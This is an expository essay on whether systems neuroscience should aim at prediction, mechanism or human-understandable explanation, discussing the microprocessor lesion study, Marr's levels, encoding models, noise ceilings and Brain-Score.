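# The goals of systems neuroscience: prediction, mechanism or human-understandable explanation

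## What systems neuroscience studies and what it could aim for

Systems neuroscience studies how populations of neurons, acting together, produce perception, thought, emotion and behaviour. It lies between cellular neuroscience, which studies single nerve cells and their molecules, and psychology, which studies what people and animals do. According to *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* (Gao, 2026), the field has moved over the past two decades from single neurons and small circuits (sets of connected units to which researchers ascribe a particular function) towards recording and manipulating thousands to millions of cells across the brain. Researchers in the field disagree about whether to aim for accurate prediction, knowledge of the mechanism, or explanations that a person can follow.

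### Measuring and intervening

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode next to a cell picks up each spike as a change in voltage, and modern silicon probes have hundreds of contacts, so they can record many cells at once. Calcium imaging records more cells, but with less precise timing. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters give the neurons a protein that glows when it binds calcium and film the glow through a microscope. The glow fades more slowly than a spike does, so spikes that are close together in time blur into each other. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons this way in 14 awake mice for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

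Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, and researchers use it mostly on people. It tracks blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds as blood flow to active tissue rises. Each point in the image pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. Every method has a bias. Gao writes, for example, that optical methods favour the upper layers of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, and that electrode arrays miss many small neurons.

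Recordings show which activity accompanies a sight or a movement. To learn what that activity does, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system, and see what else changes. An intervention that removes or silences a part is called an ablation. Lesions destroy tissue permanently, while some drugs silence a region for minutes or hours. A weak current through an electrode excites the cells near its tip. In optogenetics, researchers insert the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron so that a flash of light can switch those cells on or off within milliseconds.

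The standard example of what recording can find comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in a cat's visual cortex that did not fire in response to round spots. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, one cell then began firing rapidly as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. The cell was responding to the faint line of shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, and the dot had little effect. *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reported very similar cells in monkeys.

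A cell of this kind responds to a bar of light in one small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and responds most when the bar has a particular orientation. It might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 10 times for a slanted one and hardly at all for a horizontal one. Neuroscientists say such a cell is tuned to vertical, and call the plot of its firing rate against orientation a tuning curve. The curve is a very small encoding model, a model that predicts neural activity from a stimulus or behaviour.

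### Three aims

Researchers who aim at prediction want a model that accurately forecasts neural activity or behaviour, such as the V1 cell's response to any picture, and sometimes they want to use the forecasts to control the brain. Researchers who aim at mechanism want to find the parts that produce the phenomenon, what each part does and how the parts are organised. For example, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the V1 cell gets its preference from input cells whose round receptive fields lie along a line. Researchers who aim at human-understandable explanation want an account that a trained person can reason with, such as "early visual cortex detects edges, and later areas combine them into shapes".

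The third aim, human-understandable explanation, depends on intelligibility. A model is intelligible if a person can foresee its consequences without running it. This usually requires compression, which means describing many observations with a much shorter rule. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, in The Transmitter, gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's theory of the spike, which reduces the spike to four variables and a handful of parameters.

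Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes mechanism from intelligibility. The two are easy to confuse because a good account of a mechanism often makes readers feel that they understand it. Thompson treats an explanation as a special kind of description whose quality depends mainly on how it relates to the phenomenon, and understanding as something that a person or a scientific community achieves. A scientist can therefore master a false theory, and an explanation can be true before anyone knows how to use it.

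Researchers have more than three aims. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, listed twelve goals of modelling, including realism about cells and synapses, realism about behaviour, compactness, clinical relevance and usefulness outside neuroscience. They asked modellers to rate their own papers on each goal from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (absolutely essential), and 113 authors rated 251 papers. Interpretability had the highest average rating and clinical relevance the lowest, but ratings varied widely between papers. The organisers recruited respondents through personal e-mails, mailing lists and Twitter, so the survey is better evidence that goals differ than of how common each one is.

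A model can serve one aim and fail another. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight artificial networks to predict the activity of V1 neurons in freely moving mice. The networks had the same training data and objective, and differed only in the design of the part that processes the image. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533 between predicted and recorded activity. The researchers then froze the networks and tested how well a linear read-out of their internal activity could identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. The read-out was right 78% of the time for one of the two networks and 61% for the other, so they organise visual information differently despite their similar prediction scores. Lima and colleagues state that models of this type are not mechanistic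 models of the cortex at the level of its circuits.

The opposite case is a model that copies the parts but is too large for a person to reason with. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain. The wiring came from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model's output depends on this wiring. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run of 100.

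However, nobody can trace the effects of some 50 million synapses in their head, so anyone who wants to know what one neuron does in the simulation has to run it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, considered an even more detailed simulation and wrote that, if running it were the only way to predict behaviour, they would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. Shiu and colleagues did get something simpler out of their model, but only by stimulating and silencing simulated neurons one at a time. They found 47 that respond to sugar and suffice to start feeding, of which 14 are also necessary for the motor neuron's normal response.

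### Three grades of prediction

"The model predicts the brain" can mean several things, depending on how far the test lies from the data that the model learned from.

The least demanding test of a model is how well it predicts held-out data, the part of a data set that researchers did not use to train it. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the responses of mouse visual cortex to natural videos and tested it on other natural videos. They scored its predictions with a correlation scaled so that 1 is the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much a neuron's response varies across repeats of the same stimulus. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the median score across neurons exceeded 0.65.

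New kinds of stimuli are a harder test, because a model's predictions can depend on regularities of natural scenes that artificial patterns lack. Wang and colleagues showed the same mice small drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of random dots, none of which they had used to train any part of the network. The median score for the drifting stripes passed 0.55 with only 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse. Networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to match that.

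The most demanding grade is prediction of the results of interventions. A new picture still reaches the neurons through the animal's own eyes, whereas a current or a flash of light changes the neurons directly, and recordings of an undisturbed brain may hold no information about what will follow. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, show why with a simulated system that has two attractors, states towards which activity settles and where it stays. Its state x changes according to

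dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + σ dW

Here a, c and d determine where the two attractors lie and how hard it is to pass from one to the other, σ dW is random noise, u is the experimenter's input, and b is the system's sensitivity to that input. Without input, u is zero and the term bu vanishes, so two systems that differ only in b behave the same way, and no amount of passive recording could tell them apart. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data cannot single out one model among its rivals. If the experimenter applies the same input to both systems, the more sensitive one may cross to the other attractor while the less sensitive one stays where it was. The demonstration is mathematical and computational, and involves no brain recordings.

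The fly simulation has passed a test at this level on living animals. Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis if activated, then activated each type in real flies using optogenetics. With the simulated cells firing at 50 spikes a second, the model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 caused some extension.

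### Marr's levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts run that algorithm. These are known as Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

In object recognition, for example, the visual system's task at the computational level is to identify a cup whatever its distance, angle and lighting, because an animal needs to know what is in front of it. This is difficult because every view of the cup produces a different pattern of activity, and the patterns for cups are mixed up with the patterns for bowls. One proposal at the algorithmic level is that the brain "untangles" them in stages. Each stage transforms the activity a little, until all the cup patterns lie on one side of a simple boundary. The implementational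 level concerns the neurons and synapses that perform these transformations, along a chain of areas from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex.

An answer at one level doesn't determine the answers at the others, since different algorithms can solve the same problem and different physical parts can run the same algorithm. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites untangling as a typical explanation in the field. She says most systems neuroscientists look for explanations at roughly the algorithmic level, meaning simplified, step-by-step accounts of how a system transforms information. Such accounts leave out most of the detail but still let scientists reason about the system and plan new experiments.

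### Three roles of large learned models

Large artificial networks have several roles in this subject, and a claim about a network in one role may not hold for a network in another.

Some networks are trained directly on brain data to match the brain's activity. Wang and colleagues' network is a neural foundation model, a large network trained on recordings from many neurons or animals and then adapted to new animals, stimuli or tasks. Its shared core learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that deal with that animal's gaze, behaviour and individual neurons.

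A task-trained network first learns a task other than predicting brain activity, and researchers then compare its internal activity with the brain's. Thompson describes a network that learned to classify natural sounds. Researchers use the activity of its internal units as the input to an encoding model and test how well the model predicts responses in the auditory brain. In one such study, the network's activity predicted these responses better than the best features that scientists had designed by hand.

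Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, extended the comparison to interventions. They trained networks on photographs with a rule that encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex do. They matched positions in a network to electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, then simulated the effect of a current at each position to predict how the real current would shift the monkeys' choices between two images. Predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.53, though the model tended to overestimate their size.

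In the remaining role, the network itself is what researchers want to explain, whether or not it resembles a brain. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain an artificial network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives as examples the circuits in language models that continue a sequence or suppress irrelevant input. Many of the methods come from neuroscience, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* lists the tuning of single units and the ablation of circuits among them. But as Lindsay points out, researchers can observe every unit and connection of an artificial network at once and change any of them at will, which they cannot yet do with even the simplest animal.

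One network can have two of these roles. Lima and colleagues trained networks on mouse recordings as models of V1, then froze them and made them objects of study by examining what their internal units respond to.

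## Why neuroscientists began to question their aims

In the 2010s neuroscientists were recording more cells, mapping more connections and simulating larger networks than ever before. Some of them doubted that this would lead to an explanation of the brain, because the field had not agreed on what such an explanation would contain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how the brain works, so neuroscientists tend to judge a method by whether it finds interesting patterns in the data.
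2. The same methods find similar patterns in a machine that engineers fully understand, but those patterns do not reveal how the machine works.
3. More data and sharper tools would produce more patterns of the same kind.

Therefore, more data and better tools will not bring progress unless neuroscientists say what an explanation would be and check their results against it.

### Lazebnik's radio

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a machine comes from the cell biologist Lazebnik (2002). In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, he complained that biologists in his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, yet the more facts they collected, the less they seemed to understand. His school mathematics teacher had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor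 radio.

The radio has about a hundred parts, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. The imaginary biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire connects a long extendable rod to the rest of the radio, so the biologists call the rod the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios need a graphite part instead and play well without the rod. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs.

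Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of the parts, their connections and the effects of removing them. Lazebnik granted that the catalogue is enough for some repairs, since a burned part looks different from the same part in a working radio. But if several adjustable parts are out of tune, they look normal and have the right connections, so the catalogue is little help, though an engineer could still fix the radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers share a standard circuit diagram that includes the key values of each part, so they can calculate what the circuit will do, whereas biologists draw a favourite protein with arrows to everything else. He answered the objection that cells are too complex for engineers' methods by arguing that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

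Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about neuroscience. His researchers measure voltages on a computer's circuit board, film the heat from its parts and test machines that have been hit with a hammer. They compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault from weakened correlations between parts. The diagnosis is useful, but they still cannot explain how a computer works. Because both stories are thought experiments, Lazebnik and Brown could choose what their researchers found.

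### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment in simulation. They explained in the 2016 preprint that they did so because neuroscience lacks a good way to evaluate whether a theory is good. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran Atari's video game console. Another team had already stripped the casing off such chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. The resulting map, the chip's equivalent of a connectome, was accurate enough to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip ran real games.

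Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation ran far too slowly for anyone to play, so the chip only started the games up.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The arithmetic unit that does this contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscientists' methods would produce an account like this. They recognised other standards of understanding, such as being able to repair a system or replace a part with a synthetic one, but chose this one because they could check their results against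 the known answer.

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors of one region into types by their connections. Some types made sense. One contained transistors that store a digital state, and two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups showed little about how the processor uses them.

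For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. They reported these counts:

| Games that a lesion stopped | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps perform some simple function, such as adding two binary digits, that many programs use. A researcher who did not know the chip might instead conclude from the 186 that it has "*Donkey Kong* transistors" and "*Space Invaders* transistors". A lesion correctly shows that one game cannot start without a given transistor, but not what the transistor does, and the pattern would probably not hold for other games.

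Jonas and Kording measured tuning by counting a "spike" whenever a transistor switched from off to on, then plotting each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, similar to that of a V1 cell that prefers vertical bars. But none of the five examples in the paper directly helps set a pixel's brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, as did the screen's brightness. Likewise, a neuron can appear tuned to a quantity whether it calculates that quantity or is only upstream or downstream of the calculation.

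Jonas and Kording analyzed correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, which would suggest that the transistors act independently. But when they assumed independence, their predictions of how often many transistors would switch together were badly wrong. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlations in neurons, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. A chip whose parts interact in a very simple way produces almost the same statistics, so the combination is poor evidence for any particular kind of interaction.

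An electrode in the brain also picks up the local field potential, a slow signal that pools the activity of many nearby cells. Jonas and Kording imitated it by adding up the switching in each region of the chip and smoothing the result. The regions had different rhythms, and the signal's strength varied with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists take this relation as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. Others look to a region's rhythms for clues to what it computes. The chip's particular rhythms are by-products of its computation, and it is hard to see how the chip could be self-organised.

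Next they tried Granger causality, a method for inferring which region influences which from recordings alone. It compares two equations for the activity Y of one region at time t:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₖX(t−k) + error

If adding the past of another region, X, makes the error smaller, then X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording also included the past of the remaining regions in both equations, and set k to 20. The method correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect. It also indicated that two parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall*. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told the true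 effects from the false ones.

Dimensionality reduction describes the activity of many units as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals while the chip ran *Space Invaders*, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor, but knowing only that it has a clock and sometimes reads from memory explains very little about how it computes.

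The study drew attention well beyond the field. According to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), The Economist called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016) quotes a blogger who said the preprint had prompted "soul searching about what we're trying to achieve in cognitive neuroscience".

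### Krakauer and colleagues on behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that neuroscientists had come to treat causal manipulation as if it were understanding. Silencing a circuit can show that an animal needs it for some behaviour, and stimulating the circuit can show that its activity is enough to trigger the behaviour. Neither result reveals the steps by which the animal produces the behaviour. They wrote that researchers often hide this gap with a filler verb, as in "circuit X underlies behaviour Y", which sounds like an explanation but only repeats that changing X changed Y.

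Part of their case is that the same behaviour can arise from different circuits, or from one circuit in different configurations, and that one circuit can take part in several behaviours. Facts about a single circuit may therefore describe only one way of producing a behaviour.

The clearest example from Krakauer and colleagues is how animals tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed an algorithm that uses the difference in arrival time between the ears. Signals from the two ears travel along lines that delay them by different amounts, towards detectors that respond only when both signals arrive together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so it activates the detector whose lines delay the left ear's signal just long enough for the right ear's signal to catch up. The position of the active detector thus corresponds to the direction of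 the sound. Researchers later looked for delay lines and coincidence detectors in barn owls and largely found them. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording and staining would have produced this explanation if nobody had first worked out the problem and a possible solution.

They make the same point about the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Doctors know that the loss of dopamine, a chemical messenger, causes this slowness and that medication partly reverses it, but this does not explain why less dopamine should make people slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients lack an implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy differently. Similar experiments in mice then found cells whose activity follows the vigour of movement, and silencing those cells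 made movement less vigorous.

Krakauer and colleagues also think the microprocessor study treated behaviour wrongly. They write that ten seconds of a game without a player is only a fragment, and that even a complete recording of a real game would not help without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the play, including the positions of the figures, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements.

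This advice would probably not have been enough to understand the chip. A processor with quite a different design could run the same game, so observing the game alone cannot identify the 6502's design. Krakauer and colleagues themselves point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, which limits what they can learn from behaviour. Some discoveries also start with neurons rather than behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel found orientation tuning by accident while recording from single cells. Krakauer and colleagues do allow for exceptions. They say that behavioural work should come first "in most cases", and want experiments on neurons to continue alongside it.

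### Objections and replies

Many critics objected that a chip is too unlike a brain for the comparison to matter. A commenter on Slashdot quoted the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the 6502 is "about as different from a brain as it could be". Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, similarly contrasts the radio, which comes with an instruction manual, with a cell, whose circuits come from a chaotic process of evolution. Jonas and Kording accept that neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than a transistor, and that other parts of the brain can take over from damaged ones. But they reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic, it has one type of transistor, and the experimenter can observe and change everything in it.

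The reply is stronger for some analyses than for others. If a method works poorly on brains because they are large or the recordings are incomplete, it should do better on the chip. But some methods might depend on features that brains have and the chip lacks. A fault in any one of 1,560 transistors stops every game, whereas losing one cell matters little in most animals. Lesion studies of the brain usually damage whole areas, and the chip study did not test the equivalent. Jonas and Kording suggest that destroying the entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, though they would not count that as understanding.

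Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively, and they themselves describe the study as a test of the "naïve use" of these approaches. A good lesion experiment compares tasks that differ in a single respect, but starting up a video game involves a large share of the processor. They also used each analysis largely separately, whereas a laboratory would use one result to design the next experiment. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but add that neuroscientists also find it extremely hard to identify a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain. They also suggest developing theories about what to look for, such as an adder, and using analyses that search for hierarchical structure or combine data from several processors. This suggests that skilled researchers could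 learn much more about the chip than the study did.

The tools have also produced discoveries. Brown acknowledges that molecular biologists' methods led to many, if not all, of the drugs now on the market. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, goes further and argues that biologists can edit a genome as a programmer edits software, and so alter an organism without deeply understanding its complexity. Both points are good evidence that the methods are useful, but they don't show that the methods yield explanations, because a treatment can work long before anyone knows why.

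### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay accepts the worry behind the chip study but proposes task-trained networks as a better test system. She writes that high-dimensional systems are hard to understand but easy to find stories in, so neuroscientists need to know which of their tools lead to true ones. An artificial network can help with this as long as it satisfies the assumptions of the method under test, even if it doesn't work as the brain does. Many networks satisfy them more naturally than a chip does, since their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, which is also how many systems neuroscientists think of neurons.

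Jonas and Kording chose a chip because they already knew how it worked, but Lindsay sees an advantage in using trained networks, whose algorithms nobody knows in advance. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and may develop methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expected. She proposes that they test each insight with a further experiment on the network and grade the method by the outcome. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret. The next is for results that give some intuition but do not suggest an experiment, the third is for results that do suggest one, and the highest is for results that the experiment confirms.

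Lindsay gives the example of a network that classifies noisy images of handwritten digits. An analysis might separate patterns of network activity that reflect the digit from patterns that reflect the noise. If that account is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and to report every result, including failures. The paper proposes this programme but does not carry it out, though she cites earlier work in which sharply tuned units mattered less for a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected.

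Lindsay concedes that methods that depend on internal noise, rhythms or field potentials would be difficult to test under the proposal, because most artificial networks have none of these. A shallow claim can also pass an easy experimental test. If someone repeated the lesion of a supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor, *Donkey Kong* would fail again. The claim would prove wrong only when tested with new games or a different program, so the experiment has to be one where a wrong account would predict the wrong result.

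### Wrong aims or weak methods?

The microprocessor study is evidence that common methods are weak, at least when researchers use them one by one and without a hypothesis, but not that explanation is the wrong aim. Jonas and Kording took that aim for granted, and people can already explain how the chip works. Someone who only wants prediction already has it, because the simulation that Jonas and Kording started from reproduces the games and shows what any lesion will do. The methods failed only in that they didn't produce an account that a person could use to reason about the processor.

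The argument is stronger as a case for neuroscientists saying what they are looking for. Finding a tuned transistor is progress if the goal is to find correlates of brightness, but a distraction if the goal is to explain how the chip computes. Even if neuroscientists say what an explanation would contain, though, there may be no such explanation of the brain. A small team designed the 6502 in modules that engineers could follow, but evolution did not have to make brains understandable. Jonas and Kording write that if the brain is simple, people may eventually guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it is not, this approach may never converge. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. If extensive testing showed that simple accounts of artificial networks are mostly out of reach, she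 would want neuroscientists to take that finding seriously too.

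## The case for prediction and control

Neuroscientists can try to predict what the brain will do even if nobody finds an account of it that is short enough for a person to follow. *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) argued that researchers should often put prediction first even where a simple explanation may exist, because they can't know beforehand whether one does. The argument applies to neuroscience with little change. A forecast of new data can turn out wrong, whereas a researcher can nearly always find an explanation that fits data already collected. A good forecast can also be useful before anyone knows why it works.

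Yarkoni and Westfall still see explanation as a goal. They expect that focusing on prediction for a time would eventually improve it, because many psychological theories fit the data set that inspired them but fail on new data.

### Why researchers test models on new data

Researchers fit a model by choosing the parameter values that minimize its errors in one sample. Part of the pattern in any sample is chance, so the chosen values partly reflect chance too, which statisticians call overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall give the example of predicting an outcome from 20 weak predictors in a sample of 50 people. On average, the fitted equation appears to explain 45% of the variance in the outcome, but it explains only 2% in new people. The true relationship explains 7%. With five strong predictors and 200 people, overfitting almost disappears, and the fitted equation explains 32% of the variance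 in the sample and 30% in new people.

Researchers can overfit data, just as statistical models can. A researcher may try two outcome measures and report the one that worked, or stop collecting data once the result looks significant. Yarkoni and Westfall call this "procedural overfitting" and cite a demonstration that a moderate amount of such flexibility can raise the false positive rate above 60%. In a survey they also cite, 38% of psychologists admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the results. Such practices can produce findings that later studies fail to confirm. In the mid-1990s, for example, small genetics studies reported single gene variants that explained 3% to 7% of the variance in traits such as novelty seeking. Later studies, often with more than 10,000 people, found tiny effects or none.

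A test on held-out data exposes both kinds of overfitting, because an account tailored to one sample has no special advantage on another. Researchers can also learn from it that they are wrong, which they often don't in ordinary practice. *Putting Psychology to the Test* contrasts civil engineers, whose bridges fall down if they miscalculate, with psychologists, who can misinterpret *p* values for a whole career without noticing. Held-out data protects against overfitting only as long as nobody uses it to make decisions. A laboratory that tries fifty models on the same test set and reports the best has started to overfit that set.

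Yarkoni and Westfall also make a more surprising claim, that the most realistic model is not always the best predictor. The reason is that the expected squared error of a prediction has several components:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A realistic model of a neural circuit might have little bias but hundreds of unknown parameters. A small data set can't determine them all, so the model's predictions vary widely between samples, and a cruder model with more bias but less variance may predict better.

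This is a good reason to use the cruder model for forecasting, but it also means that the best predictor may succeed because of simplifications its makers know to be false. Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction replaces explanation*, call the replacement of explanation by prediction a threat to psychological science. Larger data sets somewhat reduce the conflict between predictive accuracy and realism, because variance falls as data accumulate and a realistic model's complexity then adds less to its prediction error.

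### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

To build a model that predicts how neurons in a mouse's V1 respond to photographs, a laboratory can show the mouse most of the pictures once, to train the model, and a smaller set many times, to test it. In the experiment behind *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, six mice saw between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images. The researchers showed 500 of the images ten times each and reserved them for testing.

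The laboratory then needs to turn each picture into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the strength of a vertical edge at each location. It can take these features from a task-trained network or learn them from the neural recordings. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning Model* calls the second approach data-driven.

A readout converts these features into a predicted response for each neuron. Wang and colleagues, whose model of mouse visual cortex is a data-driven one, use

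r = exp(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of features at the neuron's receptive field, w is a list of weights that set how much each feature affects the prediction for this neuron, and b sets the neuron's baseline activity. The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, since a neuron cannot fire a negative number of times. Training adjusts the weights and the features to minimise the sum of r − y log r over all neurons and moments, where y is the recorded response. For repeated showings of one stimulus, this sum is smallest when r equals the average recorded response. Wang and colleagues found that this rule gave predictions 9.6% better than the more familiar rule of minimising squared errors.

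After training, the researchers fix the weights and predict the responses to the test pictures. For each neuron, they average the recorded responses over the repeats and correlate these averages with the predictions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the average of a few noisy responses still contains noise. The noise ceiling for a neuron is

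ceiling = √[S / (S + σ²/N)]

where S is the variance of the neuron's true average response from one stimulus to another, σ² is the variance of its noise and N is the number of repeats. Nobody can observe S directly, but averaging over repeats shrinks the noise and leaves S unchanged, so researchers can estimate S by comparing the variance of single responses with that of the averages. Dividing the raw correlation by the ceiling gives the normalised correlation.

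For example, if the raw correlation is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.70, the normalised correlation is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. Squaring the raw correlation and the ceiling shows that the model explains 0.25 of the variance in the averaged responses, while a perfect model would explain 0.49. The model therefore explains 0.25/0.49, or about 51%, of the explainable variance. A paper that reports 0.71 and one that reports 51% may be describing equally good models. Similarly, the score of 0.65 that Wang and colleagues' model exceeded on new mice corresponds to about 42% of the explainable variance for a typical neuron.

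The correction makes experiments easier to compare. With ten repeats, a ceiling of 0.70 means the noise variance is about ten times the signal variance. If the laboratory had shown each test picture forty times, the ceiling would have been about 0.89 and the same model's raw correlation about 0.64, but its normalised correlation would still have been 0.71.

Normalised scores can still overstate how well a model predicts neural activity. Researchers usually leave out neurons that respond unreliably, since dividing by a ceiling near zero gives meaningless results. The minimodel study recorded 29,608 neurons and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably to the test images, so its scores describe about half of the cells. A correlation also ignores scale, so it does not penalise a model that predicts twice the true firing rate for every picture. "Explainable" here means whatever repeats when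 the stimulus repeats. If a neuron fires more because the mouse has started running, the formula counts the extra activity as noise, although a model given the running speed could predict some of it.

### Brain-Score and the NeuroAI Turing Test

Different laboratories used to test their models on different recordings, which made it hard to say which model was best. Brain-Score, a platform that Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues launched in 2018, runs the same tests on every model. It shows each submitted artificial network images that monkeys have already seen. It fits a linear readout from the network's units to each recorded neuron using some of the images, predicts the responses to the others and adjusts the scores for the noise ceiling. It also compares the network's mistakes in recognising objects with those of primates. The platform publicly ranks the networks by their average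 score across the tests.

This approach, known as integrative benchmarking, makes it harder to succeed by choosing a favourable data set. But a ranking shows only which model is ahead, and every model in it might be poor. The noise ceiling is also a questionable target, because it measures how consistent one brain's responses are across repeats of the same stimulus. Healthy monkeys' brains differ, so even one monkey's brain would fall short of the ceiling as a model of another's.

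Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore propose a different standard of success. Turing's original test asks whether a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version adds that the model's internal activity should be indistinguishable from a brain's, in the sense that the model differs from each brain no more than the brains differ from one another. To carry it out, researchers

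1. choose a measure of how much two sets of responses differ,
2. apply it to every pair of animals that saw the same stimuli,
3. apply it between the model and each animal, and
4. test statistically whether the two groups of distances come from the same distribution.

The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the distances between model and animals are not systematically larger. Researchers who want to model a whole organism should do the same for behaviour.

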